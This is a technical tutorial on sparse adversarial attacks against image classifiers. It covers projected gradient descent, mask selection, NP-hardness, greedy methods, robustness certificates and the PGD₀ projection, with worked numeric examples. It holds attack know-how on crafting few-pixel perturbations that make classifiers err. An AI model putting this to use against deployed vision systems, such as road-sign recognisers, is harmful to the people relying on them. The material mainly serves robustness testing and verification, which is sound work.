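# Sparse adversarial attacks by projected gradient: choosing which few pixels or patches to change

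## What a sparse attack is and how projected gradient descent works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in pixel values, return one score per class and predict the class with the highest score. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and showed that changes a person can hardly see can flip a network's prediction. Random noise works far less well. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hard to read still left 51% correctly classified, whereas a much fainter change computed for the particular network left none. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes such computed changes as "small but intentionally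 worst-case perturbations".

A sparse attack can change only k pixels of an image, perhaps 20 of the 1,024 in a small photograph, but it can set them to any colour, whereas a dense attack can change every pixel by a small amount. The sparse changes are usually visible as scattered, odd-coloured dots, but the subject of the picture is still easy to recognise.

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) compares sparse attacks to failed pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windshield. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) adds broken pixels in LED screens and stickers on road signs. These comparisons are a bit loose, since a sticker covers one connected area and dirt isn't placed to fool a model. A stronger reason to study sparse attacks is worst-case testing. If no choice of 20 pixels and colours makes a model misclassify an image, then no accidental failure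 of 20 pixels will either. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) notes that in some fields, such as malware detection and language, an attacker can alter only a limited number of input features.

Sparse attacks appeared early in research on adversarial examples. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, chose pixels with a saliency map, which ranks them using the derivatives of the network's outputs. Their attack had a 97% success rate on handwritten digits and changed about 4% of the pixels on average. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed a single pixel (k = 1). They chose its position and colour by an evolutionary search that used only the network's output probabilities. On the original CIFAR-10 data (small colour photographs in ten classes), the attack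 succeeded on 22.6% to 35.2% of images, depending on the network.

### The attacker's loss and the margin

Write x for the image, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, y for its correct class, f_r for the score of class r, and δ for the change, so that the model receives x + δ. The classification margin is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival:

margin = f_y(x + δ) − (largest f_r(x + δ) among the wrong classes r)

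It is positive while the model is right and negative once the model misclassifies. Some attacks push the margin down directly. Gradient attacks often raise the cross-entropy instead, which is the usual training loss of a classifier:

L(x + δ, y) = −f_y(x + δ) + log Σ_r exp(f_r(x + δ))

The cross-entropy loss equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. A large rise in the loss doesn't always close the margin between the correct class and the runner-up. With ten classes, for example, the probability of the correct class can drop from 0.9 to 0.3 and still be the highest.

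In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) define the attacker's problem as maximising L(x + δ, y) over all δ in S, where S is the set of allowed changes, also called the budget. This is an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong answer. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for one chosen wrong class.

### Projected gradient descent on a dense budget

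The most common dense budget is the ℓ∞ budget: no pixel value may move by more than ε (8/255 is a typical choice), and none may leave the range from 0 to 1. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point of this budget and repeats one update:

δ ← Π_S( δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)) )

The gradient ∇L holds one number per pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel moves up or down by the same step α. Then Π_S, the projection, returns the nearest allowed point. For the ℓ∞ budget this is plain clipping: a pixel that has overshot its limit goes back to the limit, whatever the other pixels do. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

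Ignoring the sizes of the gradient entries makes sense here because each pixel has its own limit. Changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so even a pixel with a tiny gradient may as well move all the way to its limit.

Take a grey-scale image of two pixels, x = (0.50, 0.20), and a linear two-class model with

margin = 3·x₁ − 0.25·x₂ − 1.20

At the start, the margin is 1.50 − 0.05 − 1.20 = 0.25, so the model classifies the input correctly. We set ε = 0.10 and α = 0.06, and start from δ = (0, 0) to keep the arithmetic short. The loss rises when the margin falls, so the signs of the loss gradient are (−1, +1).

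- The first step gives δ = (−0.06, +0.06), which is inside the budget. The image becomes (0.44, 0.26) and the margin drops to 0.055.
- The second step gives (−0.12, +0.12), and the projection clips this to (−0.10, +0.10). The image becomes (0.40, 0.30), the margin is −0.075, and the model misclassifies.

The cross-entropy rises from 0.576 to 0.666 after the first step and to 0.731 after the second. The margin falls by 0.325 in total, and the first pixel accounts for 0.300 of that.

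The loss of a real network is much less simple than this, and gradient steps could easily end at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar loss values, without outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher maxima might exist that gradient steps do not reach. All of these runs used ℓ∞ budgets.

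### Kinds of attack and how to score them

PGD is a fixed-budget attack, meaning that the tester sets ε or k in advance and the attack searches for the highest loss within that limit. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem this way, measuring the change by its Euclidean length, and *σ-zero* (2024) measures it by the number of changed components. Croce and Hein note that one run of a minimum-norm attack gives results for every k, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each k.

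The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that the attack fails to break. At a budget of zero, it equals ordinary ("clean") accuracy. The literature defines attack success rate in two ways. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) define it so that it equals one minus robust accuracy in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of gradient attacks, which counts inputs the model already got wrong as successes. Croce and Hein use the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack breaks. One CIFAR-10 network in the tests of Zhong and Liu had a clean accuracy of 76.2% and a robust accuracy of 16.8% at k = 20. Its attack success rate is 83.2% on the first definition and 78.0% on the second.

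Measured robust accuracy also depends as much on the attack as on the model. A combination of several attacks gave the 16.8%, while a direct adaptation of PGD to sparse budgets, run on the same network with the same k, gave 37.1%. The lower figure is the better estimate, because an attack can fail on an input that another attack would break. For the same reason, even 16.8% is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

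Attacks also differ in the access they need. A white-box attack such as PGD uses the model's weights to compute gradients, while a black-box attack only submits inputs and reads outputs. In the score-based setting, the attacker sees the scores of all classes; in a stricter setting, it sees only the predicted label. Sparse-RS, by Croce and colleagues, is score-based. It randomly swaps some of the chosen pixels for others and keeps the swap only if the loss improves.

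### The sparse budget, and what counts as one change

In a colour image, let δ_ij be the change to channel j (red, green or blue) of pixel i. Croce and Hein count a pixel as changed if any of its channels changes:

‖δ‖₀ = the number of pixels i with δ_ij ≠ 0 for at least one channel j

A sparse attack must then satisfy ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k, called an ℓ0 limit, and keep all values of x + δ between 0 and 1. The limit counts changed pixels regardless of the size of each change, so changing a pixel by 0.001 counts as much as turning it from black to white.

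Other work counts channels. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoAdversary*, treat the three channels at one position as three separate units and call each unit a "pixel". Turning one black pixel white therefore counts as three changes. For the same k, a channel budget is stricter than a pixel budget, because k changed channels affect at most k pixels, while k changed pixels can include up to 3k changed channels.

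Whether k counts pixels or channels makes a large difference in practice. Croce and colleagues ran Sparse-RS both ways with k = 24 on a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). The network misclassified 81.0% of the test images when k counted pixels and 38.3% when k counted channels. Results reported "at k = 24" in two papers may therefore come from quite different attacks.

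Here, "location" means a unit of the image that a sparse attack can change. It is usually a pixel with all its channels, but it can also be a patch or a row.

### Splitting a sparse change into values and mask

A sparse attack has to decide where to change the image and what to put there. Zhong and Liu write the two decisions as separate variables:

δ = p ⊙ m, that is, δ_ij = p_ij · m_i

The mask m has one entry per location, which is 1 if the attack changes that location and 0 otherwise. At most k entries are 1. The values p are the amounts to add at each location, limited only by the requirement that x + p stay between 0 and 1.

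Now suppose the mask is fixed. Each entry of p has its own interval to move in, from −x_ij to 1 − x_ij, regardless of the other entries. This is the same kind of constraint as the ℓ∞ budget, only wider, and Zhong and Liu update the values with the ordinary PGD step:

p ← Π( p + α · sign(∇_p L(x + p ⊙ m, y)) )

where Π is again clipping. The loss of a deep network can still trap the attack in a poor local maximum, but that risk was there in the dense case as well.

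With k = 1, the two-pixel example has two useful masks. Under m = (1, 0), with the same step of 0.06, the margin falls from 0.25 to 0.07 to −0.11, so the attack succeeds after two steps. Under m = (0, 1), PGD raises the second pixel until it is fully white. The margin is then 1.50 − 0.25 − 1.20 = 0.05, so the model is still right. The second attack fails because of the mask, since PGD found the best value for the pixel it could change. Choosing m is the only difficulty that sparsity adds to the problem.

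### Why plain PGD does not carry over

We can also run PGD on δ directly, without the split, using a projection that returns the nearest perturbation that changes at most k pixels. This projection takes little compute, but the shape of the set it projects onto causes problems.

The dense budget is convex, meaning the average of two allowed changes is also allowed, because if two numbers lie between −ε and ε, so does their average. PGD can therefore move in a straight line between any two allowed changes without leaving the budget. The sparse budget is not convex. With k = 1, the changes (−0.5, 0) and (0, 0.8) are both allowed, but their average, (−0.25, 0.4), alters two pixels. In general, the average of two k-pixel changes can alter up to 2k pixels.

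Su and colleagues illustrate sparse attacks with a three-pixel image. Changing one pixel moves the image along one of three perpendicular lines that cross at the original image, and changing two pixels moves it within one of three planes. A one-pixel attack can switch to a different pixel only by going back through the original image or by jumping to another line.

In the two-pixel example, suppose PGD with k = 1 has reached the dead end δ = (0, 0.8). The gradient signs are still (−1, +1), so the next step proposes (−0.06, 0.86). The nearest allowed one-pixel change keeps the large entry, clipped to 0.8, and resets the small one to zero. This returns the attack to the same point at every step, although changing the first pixel alone would succeed. Changing the step size does not help, because a sign step changes both pixels by the same amount and the second is already larger. A step that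 keeps the sizes of the gradient entries can escape if it is long enough. The argument for discarding the sizes fails here because, under a sparse budget, using one pixel means leaving out another.

Croce and colleagues observe that PGD estimates robustness accurately for ℓ∞ and Euclidean budgets but not for ℓ0 budgets, which they attribute to the discrete structure of the sparse set. Zhong and Liu similarly argue that after projection onto a non-convex set, the actual update often points well away from the gradient. With only two pixels, an attacker can avoid this problem by trying both masks, but a real image has far too many masks to try.

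## How hard it is to choose the best k locations

The number of masks that select exactly k of n locations is the binomial coefficient

C(n, k) = n! / (k! · (n − k)!)

There are about 5.5 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32×32 image. A computer that tried a billion masks per second would need about 10^25 years to try them all. Other sparse attacks have far fewer masks to search. Vision transformers, which are networks that process an image as a sequence of square patches, often divide it into 196 patches, and there are about 2.3 billion ways to choose five of them. At 10,000 masks per second, trying them all would take just under three days for one image, or longer if each mask needs several gradient steps to find good values. A single 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image has only 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions. It covers 25 pixels, more than the 20 above, but they have to stay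 together, so the attacker can run PGD at every position and keep the best result.

### When sorting is enough

A large number of masks does not make the problem hard by itself. Suppose the margin is linear, with weight w_ij on channel j of pixel i:

margin = b + Σ_i Σ_j w_ij · x_ij

To lower the margin, the attacker sets a channel with a positive weight to 0 and a channel with a negative weight to 1. The largest drop that pixel i can cause is therefore

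c_i = Σ_j max( w_ij · x_ij, −w_ij · (1 − x_ij) )

Each pixel's contribution does not depend on the others, so the drops add up. The best mask consists of the k pixels with the largest c_i, and the lowest reachable margin is the starting margin minus the sum of those c_i. Sorting the 1,024 values takes almost no time and finds the exact best mask among 5.5 × 10^41 candidates. With ten classes, the attacker sorts once for each of the nine wrong classes and keeps the lowest margin.

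In the two-pixel example, where the margin is 3·x₁ − 0.25·x₂ − 1.20 and the image is (0.50, 0.20), the pixels can lower the margin by at most c₁ = 3 × 0.50 = 1.50 and c₂ = 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. The best one-pixel attack changes the first pixel and takes the margin from 0.25 to −1.25. The sort has to use these maximum drops rather than the weights. A pixel with weight 3 and value 0.05 could lower the margin by only 0.15, so the second pixel would be a better choice despite its smaller weight.

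### A proof that the general problem is NP-hard

With hidden layers, the effect of one pixel can depend on which others the attacker changes, so sorting may no longer work. The general problem is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every instance quickly, meaning in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the instance, would also give quick algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

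The usual way to prove NP-hardness is a reduction, which rewrites every instance of a known NP-hard problem as an instance of the new one. Maximum coverage, a standard NP-hard problem, works well here. The task is to choose, from a collection of sets, the k sets that together contain the most distinct items, like placing k radio masts to reach as many villages as possible.

To turn a coverage problem into a sparse attack, build a network with one grey-scale pixel per set and one hidden unit per item. All pixels start at 0. Hidden unit j takes input from the pixels whose sets contain item j, adds them up to a sum s_j, and caps the result at 1:

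h_j = min(1, s_j) = 1 − ReLU(1 − s_j)

where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) is the standard activation function of neural networks. The attacker wants to raise the total F = Σ_j h_j by changing at most k pixels.

Raising a pixel never lowers F, so the best value for every chosen pixel is 1. A hidden unit then outputs 1 if the attacker has chosen at least one of its pixels and 0 otherwise, so F is the number of covered items. The best k pixels correspond to the k sets that cover the most items. An algorithm that always found the best mask quickly would also solve maximum coverage quickly, so choosing the best mask is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer.

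To turn this into a misclassification, let F be the score of the wrong class and give the correct class a constant score of T − 1/2. The attacker can succeed exactly when some k pixels cover at least T items, so even deciding whether a successful k-pixel attack exists is NP-hard. A dense ℓ∞ attack on the same network is trivial, since the attacker raises every pixel by ε.

A small case has four pixels and six hidden units, one for each pair of pixels. With k = 2, the attacker might set pixels 1 and 2 to 1.

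- The unit for {1, 2} has the sum 2 and outputs 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1.
- The units for {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4} each have the sum 1 and output 1 − ReLU(0) = 1.
- The unit for {3, 4} has the sum 0 and outputs 1 − ReLU(1) = 0.

The total is 5 instead of 6 because each pixel scores 3 on its own, but the two share a unit. By symmetry every other pair also scores 5, so no choice of two pixels scores higher, although a mask with four entries of one half would reach 6.

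Overlaps like this make sorting fail. In another network with six hidden units, pixels A and D both feed units 2, 3, 4 and 5, pixel B feeds units 1, 2 and 3, and pixel C feeds units 4, 5 and 6. A and D each score 4 on their own, while B and C each score 3. With k = 2, sorting selects A and D, which still score only 4 together because they feed the same units. The best choice is B and C, which score 6 together.

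### Hardness results for other attack problems

Two papers on adversarial attacks make hardness claims that are easily confused with the hardness of choosing the best k locations. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, study a dense attack that moves every pixel either up or down by ε, which gives 2^p combinations for p pixels. They call the problem NP-hard on the grounds that exhaustive search needs that many queries to the model. But a large number of combinations doesn't by itself make a problem hard. On a linear classifier, the signs of the weights give the best direction for every pixel, however many combinations there are. They also cite the general hardness of maximising set functions, which establishes that some such functions are hard to maximise, but not that theirs is.

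Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, do prove a result, for an attacker who faces many linear classifiers at once. The attacker looks for a single perturbation, limited in Euclidean length, that produces a given average error over the whole collection. Perdomo and Singer prove that this is NP-complete when the number of classifiers can grow, and that it takes only polynomial time when the number is fixed. Their perturbation may alter every pixel. The hard part is finding a combination of classifiers that one perturbation can fool together, so the theorem doesn't establish anything about choosing pixels. (With a single linear classifier, sorting solves the sparse problem, as above.)

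### What NP-hardness does not imply

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the best k locations for every network and every image. The proof uses networks built to encode coverage problems, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such networks. The proof doesn't show whether the problem is much easier on typical trained networks or about as hard.

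The dense ℓ∞ problem is also NP-hard for ReLU networks in general, but the 100,000 restarts by Mądry and colleagues suggest that PGD does well on it in practice. NP-hardness alone therefore can't explain why PGD works less well for sparse attacks than for dense ones.

An attacker doesn't need the best mask, only one that causes a misclassification, and an image close to the decision boundary may have millions of those. In the proof, k can also grow with the size of the image. For a fixed k, the number of masks grows no faster than n^k, so exhaustive search takes polynomial time. It is still impractical, because there are 2.4 × 10^12 ways to choose even five pixels of a 28×28 image.

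### Greedy selection and submodularity

In the four-pixel example, the first pixel adds 3 to the total, a second adds 2, a third adds 1 and the fourth adds nothing. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular. For a sparse attack, let F(S) be the largest increase in the loss that the attacker can achieve by changing only locations in the set S. Then F is submodular if

F(S ∪ {e}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {e}) − F(T)

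whenever S is part of T and e is a location outside T. In words, a location adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger one that contains it.

Submodularity gives a guarantee for a simple method called greedy selection, which starts with no locations and repeatedly adds the one that increases F the most until it has k. In the network with pixels A to D, it might take A first, for a score of 4, and then B or C, for a total of 5. This is better than sorting but still short of 6. To choose 20 of 1,024 pixels, greedy selection evaluates 1,024 + 1,023 + … + 1,005 = 20,290 sets. Each evaluation may need its own PGD run to find the values, so this is slow but feasible.

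If F is submodular and never falls when S grows, greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible F. Moon and colleagues credit this guarantee to Nemhauser and others (1978). To prove it, let F* be the best value for k locations. Adding all k locations of the best mask to the current set S would bring the value to at least F*. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains must sum to at least the gap F* − F(S), so at least one of them gains 1/k of the gap or more. Greedy selection picks a location that is at least as good. Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and after k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k · F*, which is less than F*/e. For k = 2 the guarantee is 75%, and the example reached 5/6, or 83%.

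Even where this bound applies, the attack can still fail. Suppose F measures the drop in the margin, the image starts with a margin of 0.8, and the best mask can lower it by 1.0. A mask that achieves 63% of that drop would leave a margin of 0.17, so the model would still be correct.

For real networks, the bigger problem is that F may not be submodular. F never falls when S grows, since the attacker can leave an extra location unchanged, but the gain from adding a location may increase as S grows instead of diminishing. Moon and colleagues give a counterexample with a linear classifier and two pixels that move from −1 to 1, where the loss is log(1 + exp(x₁ + x₂)). Moving one pixel raises the loss by 0.57, and then moving the other raises it by 1.43. The failure in this example comes from the curvature of the loss and disappears if the attacker uses the margin, which drops by the same amount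 for each pixel.

Hidden units can cause a failure that no such switch repairs. Take three pixels that start at 0 and let the attacker maximise

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1 · x₃

with k = 2. Pixels 1 and 2 do nothing on their own but score 1 together. Greedy selection takes pixel 3 first, because it is the only one with any gain, and ends with a score of 0.1, a tenth of the best. Replacing 0.1 with a smaller number makes the result as bad as one likes. A trained network may well contain units that respond only to a combination of features, so there is no reason to expect the 63% guarantee to hold for it.

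Greedy methods may still work if the violations are mild. On 100 CIFAR-10 images and an adversarially trained network, Moon and colleagues found that greedy insertion reached loss values comparable to those of white-box PGD. Local search, which alternates between adding and removing pixels, did slightly better. But their attack changes every pixel, raising the "selected" ones by ε and lowering all the others, so the results show how well these methods choose the direction of each change. They are at best weak evidence about choosing 20 pixels and leaving the rest alone.

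### Proving that no k-pixel attack exists

Attacks give only an upper limit on true robust accuracy. A lower limit requires a proof for each image that no choice of k pixels and values changes the prediction. Researchers call such a proof a certificate and the program that searches for it a verifier.

Many verifiers handle boxes, in which some pixels can take any value between 0 and 1 and the rest stay fixed. Checking one box for every set of k pixels would take far too long, so Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, use larger boxes that cover many sets at once. A covering design is a list of larger sets, called blocks, such that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one block. With seven pixels and k = 2, for example, these seven blocks of three are enough:

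{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}

Each of the 21 pairs appears in one of them. If the verifier proves that the model's prediction stays the same in all seven boxes, then no two-pixel attack exists. A failed block proves nothing either way, because three pixels may be able to do what two cannot, or the verifier's estimate may be too rough. The program then splits the block into smaller ones. If a block of exactly k pixels still fails, a mixed-integer program decides the case. (This is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers can answer it exactly, but sometimes only after a very long time.)

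Later verifiers use the linear case by replacing each ReLU with straight lines above and below it, which gives a linear function that never exceeds the true margin. Sorting finds the exact minimum of that function over all k-pixel changes, and if the minimum is positive, no k-pixel change can fool the model. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) built such a bound into the earlier verifier and made it 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

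The bound is often too loose to settle an image in one step, so *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) also splits the problem by assuming that certain pixels are among the changed ones. In a 28×28 image, if the bound proves the case of two particular pixels safe, it settles all 79 million sets of five pixels that contain both. The program samples to estimate whether this splitting or a covering design will be faster for a given image.

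Before verification, Deng and colleagues ran the *σ-zero* attack and removed every image that it could break within k pixels. Their counts therefore give both limits on robust accuracy. For one fully connected network with 1,000 neurons and 100 images of handwritten digits, they are:

| k | Sets of k pixels | Images the attack did not break | Images proved safe | Mean time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
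| 3 | 8.0 × 10^7 | 91 | 91 | 4.7 s |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 82 | 81 | 82.3 s |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^12 | 68 | 47 | 192.4 s |
| 6 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 59 | 13 | 401.1 s |

At k = 3 the upper and lower bounds are equal, so robust accuracy on these images is exactly 91%. At k = 6 it could be anywhere from 13% to 59%. The times include only proofs that succeeded within the 30-minute limit per image.

Across eleven networks at k = 5, Deng and colleagues proved 641 of the 740 remaining cases. Under the same time limit, the 2024 verifier proved 100 and the version with the sorted bound proved 375. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the 2024 verifier, since Shapira and colleagues had given it five hours per image.

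Colour photographs are much harder. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tried only k = 3 on ten images. They removed the images with known attacks and proved four of the five cases that remained. The attacks on CIFAR-10 described earlier used k = 20 and k = 24, which are far beyond what exact verification can check.

### Certificates for patches

Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, put the choice of patch inside the optimisation problem. They divide the image into m separate groups of pixels and give each group g a variable G_g that is 1 if the attacker changes the group and 0 otherwise:

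‖change in group g‖₂ ≤ ε · G_g for every group, with Σ_g G_g = k

G is a mask over patches. Unlike the attackers above, this attacker can't choose arbitrary values, because ε limits the Euclidean length of the change within each group.

An exact version of the problem needs an additional yes-or-no variable for every ReLU. Nakagawa and colleagues avoid these variables with a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces products of unknowns with the entries of a matrix and keeps only constraints that a solver can handle efficiently. The resulting mixed-integer problem represents the choice of groups exactly but only approximates the network. Even so, solving it took 6.6 to 116 seconds on digits shrunk to 5×5 pixels, with two hidden layers of 5 to 20 units each and one attacked group. The integer variables do not seem worthwhile at this size, because there are only a handful of groups and solving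 a separate continuous problem for each would give the same answer, probably in about a second.

They then drop the integer variables as well. Their best replacement, called Group-Lasso, requires only that the lengths of the changes in all groups add up to at most kε. This allows every choice of k groups and also some changes spread over more groups, so a proof for the larger set also covers the original attack. Group-Lasso took less than 0.1 seconds to solve and raised the attacker's best objective by 0.34% on average. Allowing a change of length ε in every group at once raised it by 93%.

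On full-size digits, Group-Lasso certified 91% of 100 images for a small adversarially trained network, compared with 70% for the best existing method. For a larger network with ordinary training, two existing methods certified 84%, compared with 69% for Group-Lasso. In all these tests, a certificate rules out only one chosen wrong class.

### Certificates by random ablation

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, handle larger images by changing the classifier. Their classifier hides all but a few randomly chosen pixels, predicts a class from the rest, and repeats this many times, taking the majority vote as its final prediction.

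A changed pixel can affect a vote only if it is among the visible ones. If r of n pixels stay visible, the probability that at least one of k changed pixels is among them is

Δ = 1 − C(n − k, r) / C(n, r)

wherever those k pixels are. The attack can therefore take away at most a share Δ of the votes, and if the winning class has more than 1/2 + Δ, it keeps its majority. With 45 of 784 pixels visible and k = 8, Δ is about 0.38, so the winner needs about 88% of the votes. At k = 12, Δ exceeds one half and even a unanimous vote proves nothing. Because this argument applies to every mask at once, the verifier doesn't have to search through them. In practice the classifier estimates the vote shares from random samples, so the certificate holds with high statistical confidence instead of certainty.

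Levine and Feizi report a median certificate of 8 pixels for handwritten digits and 16 pixels for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs. These certificates hold only for the voting classifier, not for an ordinary network that processes the whole image. They can also be quite loose. On the digits, the attacks that Levine and Feizi tried needed a median of more than 31 changed pixels, so the true median lies between 8 and the attacks' median.

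## Projecting a dense step onto k pixels

Croce and Hein adapted PGD to sparse budgets in an attack they call PGD₀. Each iteration takes a gradient step that moves every pixel, then returns to the nearest image that differs from the original in at most k pixels:

z = x_t + η · ∇L(x_t, y) / ‖∇L(x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = P_k(z)

Here x_t is the current image, η is the step size and P_k is the projection. Dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the absolute gradient entries, makes the sizes of the moves add up to η. This step keeps the relative sizes of the gradient entries, unlike the sign step of dense PGD, so a pixel with ten times the gradient moves ten times as far.

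### Finding the nearest image

Let l_ij and u_ij be the lowest and highest values allowed for channel j of pixel i, usually 0 and 1. The projection has to minimise the squared distance to z. If pixel i keeps its original value, it contributes Σ_j (z_ij − x_ij)² to that distance. If it may change, its best value in each channel is the clipped one, q_ij = max(l_ij, min(z_ij, u_ij)), and it contributes only Σ_j (z_ij − q_ij)². Letting pixel i change therefore saves

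φ_i = Σ_j (z_ij − x_ij)² − Σ_j (z_ij − q_ij)²

The contributions of different pixels add up, so the nearest image changes the k pixels where a change reduces the distance most and leaves the rest at their original values.

Take a grey-scale image x = (0.5, 0.9, 0.2), a gradient step that leads to z = (0.9, 1.6, 0.5), and k = 1.

| Pixel | Original | After the step | Clipped | Squared distance if unchanged | Squared distance if changed | Saving |
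|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

The projection keeps pixel 1 and returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.2). Pixel 2 moved furthest, but most of its move went past white, the maximum allowed value.

Clipping first and then keeping the k largest changes can select the wrong pixels. The clipped changes are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, so with k = 2 this shortcut would keep pixels 1 and 3, at a squared distance of 0.49 from z. Keeping pixels 1 and 2, which have the largest savings, gives 0.45. The shortcut ignores the overshoot, which affects the saving. If the step proposes a move of size a and the pixel has room for only r, the saving is a² − (a − r)² = r(2a − r), which grows with a even though the clipped change stays at r.

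*Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same rule for single channels. It ranks them by the square root of the saving, which gives the same order.

The projection is exact, and for a small photograph it only requires sorting 1,024 numbers. But it finds the allowed image closest to z, which may not be the one with the highest loss, so an exact projection doesn't guarantee that PGD₀ as a whole finds the best k pixels.

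### The step size helps decide which pixel wins

Suppose the loss in the three-pixel example is linear and rises by 4δ₁ + 7δ₂ + 3δ₃. The gradient entries add up to 14, so η = 1.4 gives the step in the table above. Shorter and longer steps from the same image choose different pixels:

| η | Proposed moves | Savings | Pixel kept | Final rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.04, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.0016, 0.0049, 0.0009 | 2 | 0.7 |
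| 1.4 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.16, 0.13, 0.09 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 14 | 4, 7, 3 | 3.75, 1.39, 4.16 | 3 | 2.4 |

With a short step, no pixel reaches its limit and the saving is the squared move. PGD₀ then picks pixel 2, which has the steepest gradient, even though it is nearly white and has room for only 0.1. With a very long step, the saving is close to 2ar, which is proportional to the gradient times the available room. Sorting pixels by this product solves the linear case exactly, and pixel 3, which ranks first, is the best choice.

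Croce and Hein used a step size of η = 30000/255, or about 118, when they trained models on PGD₀ examples. If the gradient were spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value would move by only about 0.04. But a value with 1% of the total gradient moves by 1.18, which is more than the full range from black to white.

### How the chosen set locks in

Further iterations don't correct the bad choices in this example. With η = 0.14, the second step again proposes changes of 0.04 for pixel 1 and 0.03 for pixel 3, while pixel 2 is now at 0.14 before clipping and has a saving of 0.018. The projection keeps pixel 2 and resets the other two to their original values, so the third step proposes the same 0.04 and 0.03. If pixel 3 could keep its changes, it would be fully white after 27 steps, but under PGD₀ it never gets beyond the first. A pixel outside the chosen set can enter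 only if its change from a single step outranks the changes other pixels have accumulated over many.

A longer step makes this easier, but it can also stop the attack from converging. Take two black pixels, A and B, with k = 1 and a loss that rises by 2·min(δ_A, 0.25) + δ_B. Pixel A has the steeper gradient at first but can raise the loss by at most 0.5, while B can raise it by 1.

- With η = 0.15, PGD₀ raises A to 0.30, where A's gradient is zero. Each later step proposes 0.15 for B, which is less than 0.30, so the attack stays on A.
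- With η = 1, the first step raises A to 0.67. The second proposes a full 1 for B, which replaces A and stays.
- With η = 6, the attack jumps to A, then to B, then back to A, and so on forever. Its result depends on when it stops, unless it records the best image so far.

Restarting from a random point can also help. If the attack with η = 0.15 starts with B at 0.5 and A unchanged, it stays on B and reaches the best value. With two pixels, a few restarts are nearly certain to include such a start. When the attack changes 20 of 1,024 pixels, a random mask shares on average 0.4 pixels with any particular successful mask, so restarts are useful mainly when a great many masks succeed.

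In optimisation research, a gradient step followed by keeping the largest entries is known as iterative hard thresholding. PGD₀ is a version of it with limits on the pixel values and a normalised gradient. Beck and Eldar (2012), in *Sparsity Constrained Nonlinear Optimization*, worked out where this method can come to rest when it minimises a smooth function f with step size 1/L and no limits on the values. Once it has chosen its full number of entries, it rests wherever the gradient is zero on the chosen entries and every entry i outside them satisfies

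(1/L) · |∂f/∂x_i| ≤ the smallest chosen entry, in absolute value

The left side is the most an outside entry can change in one step. Shorter steps make the condition easier to meet, so they add resting points and never remove any.

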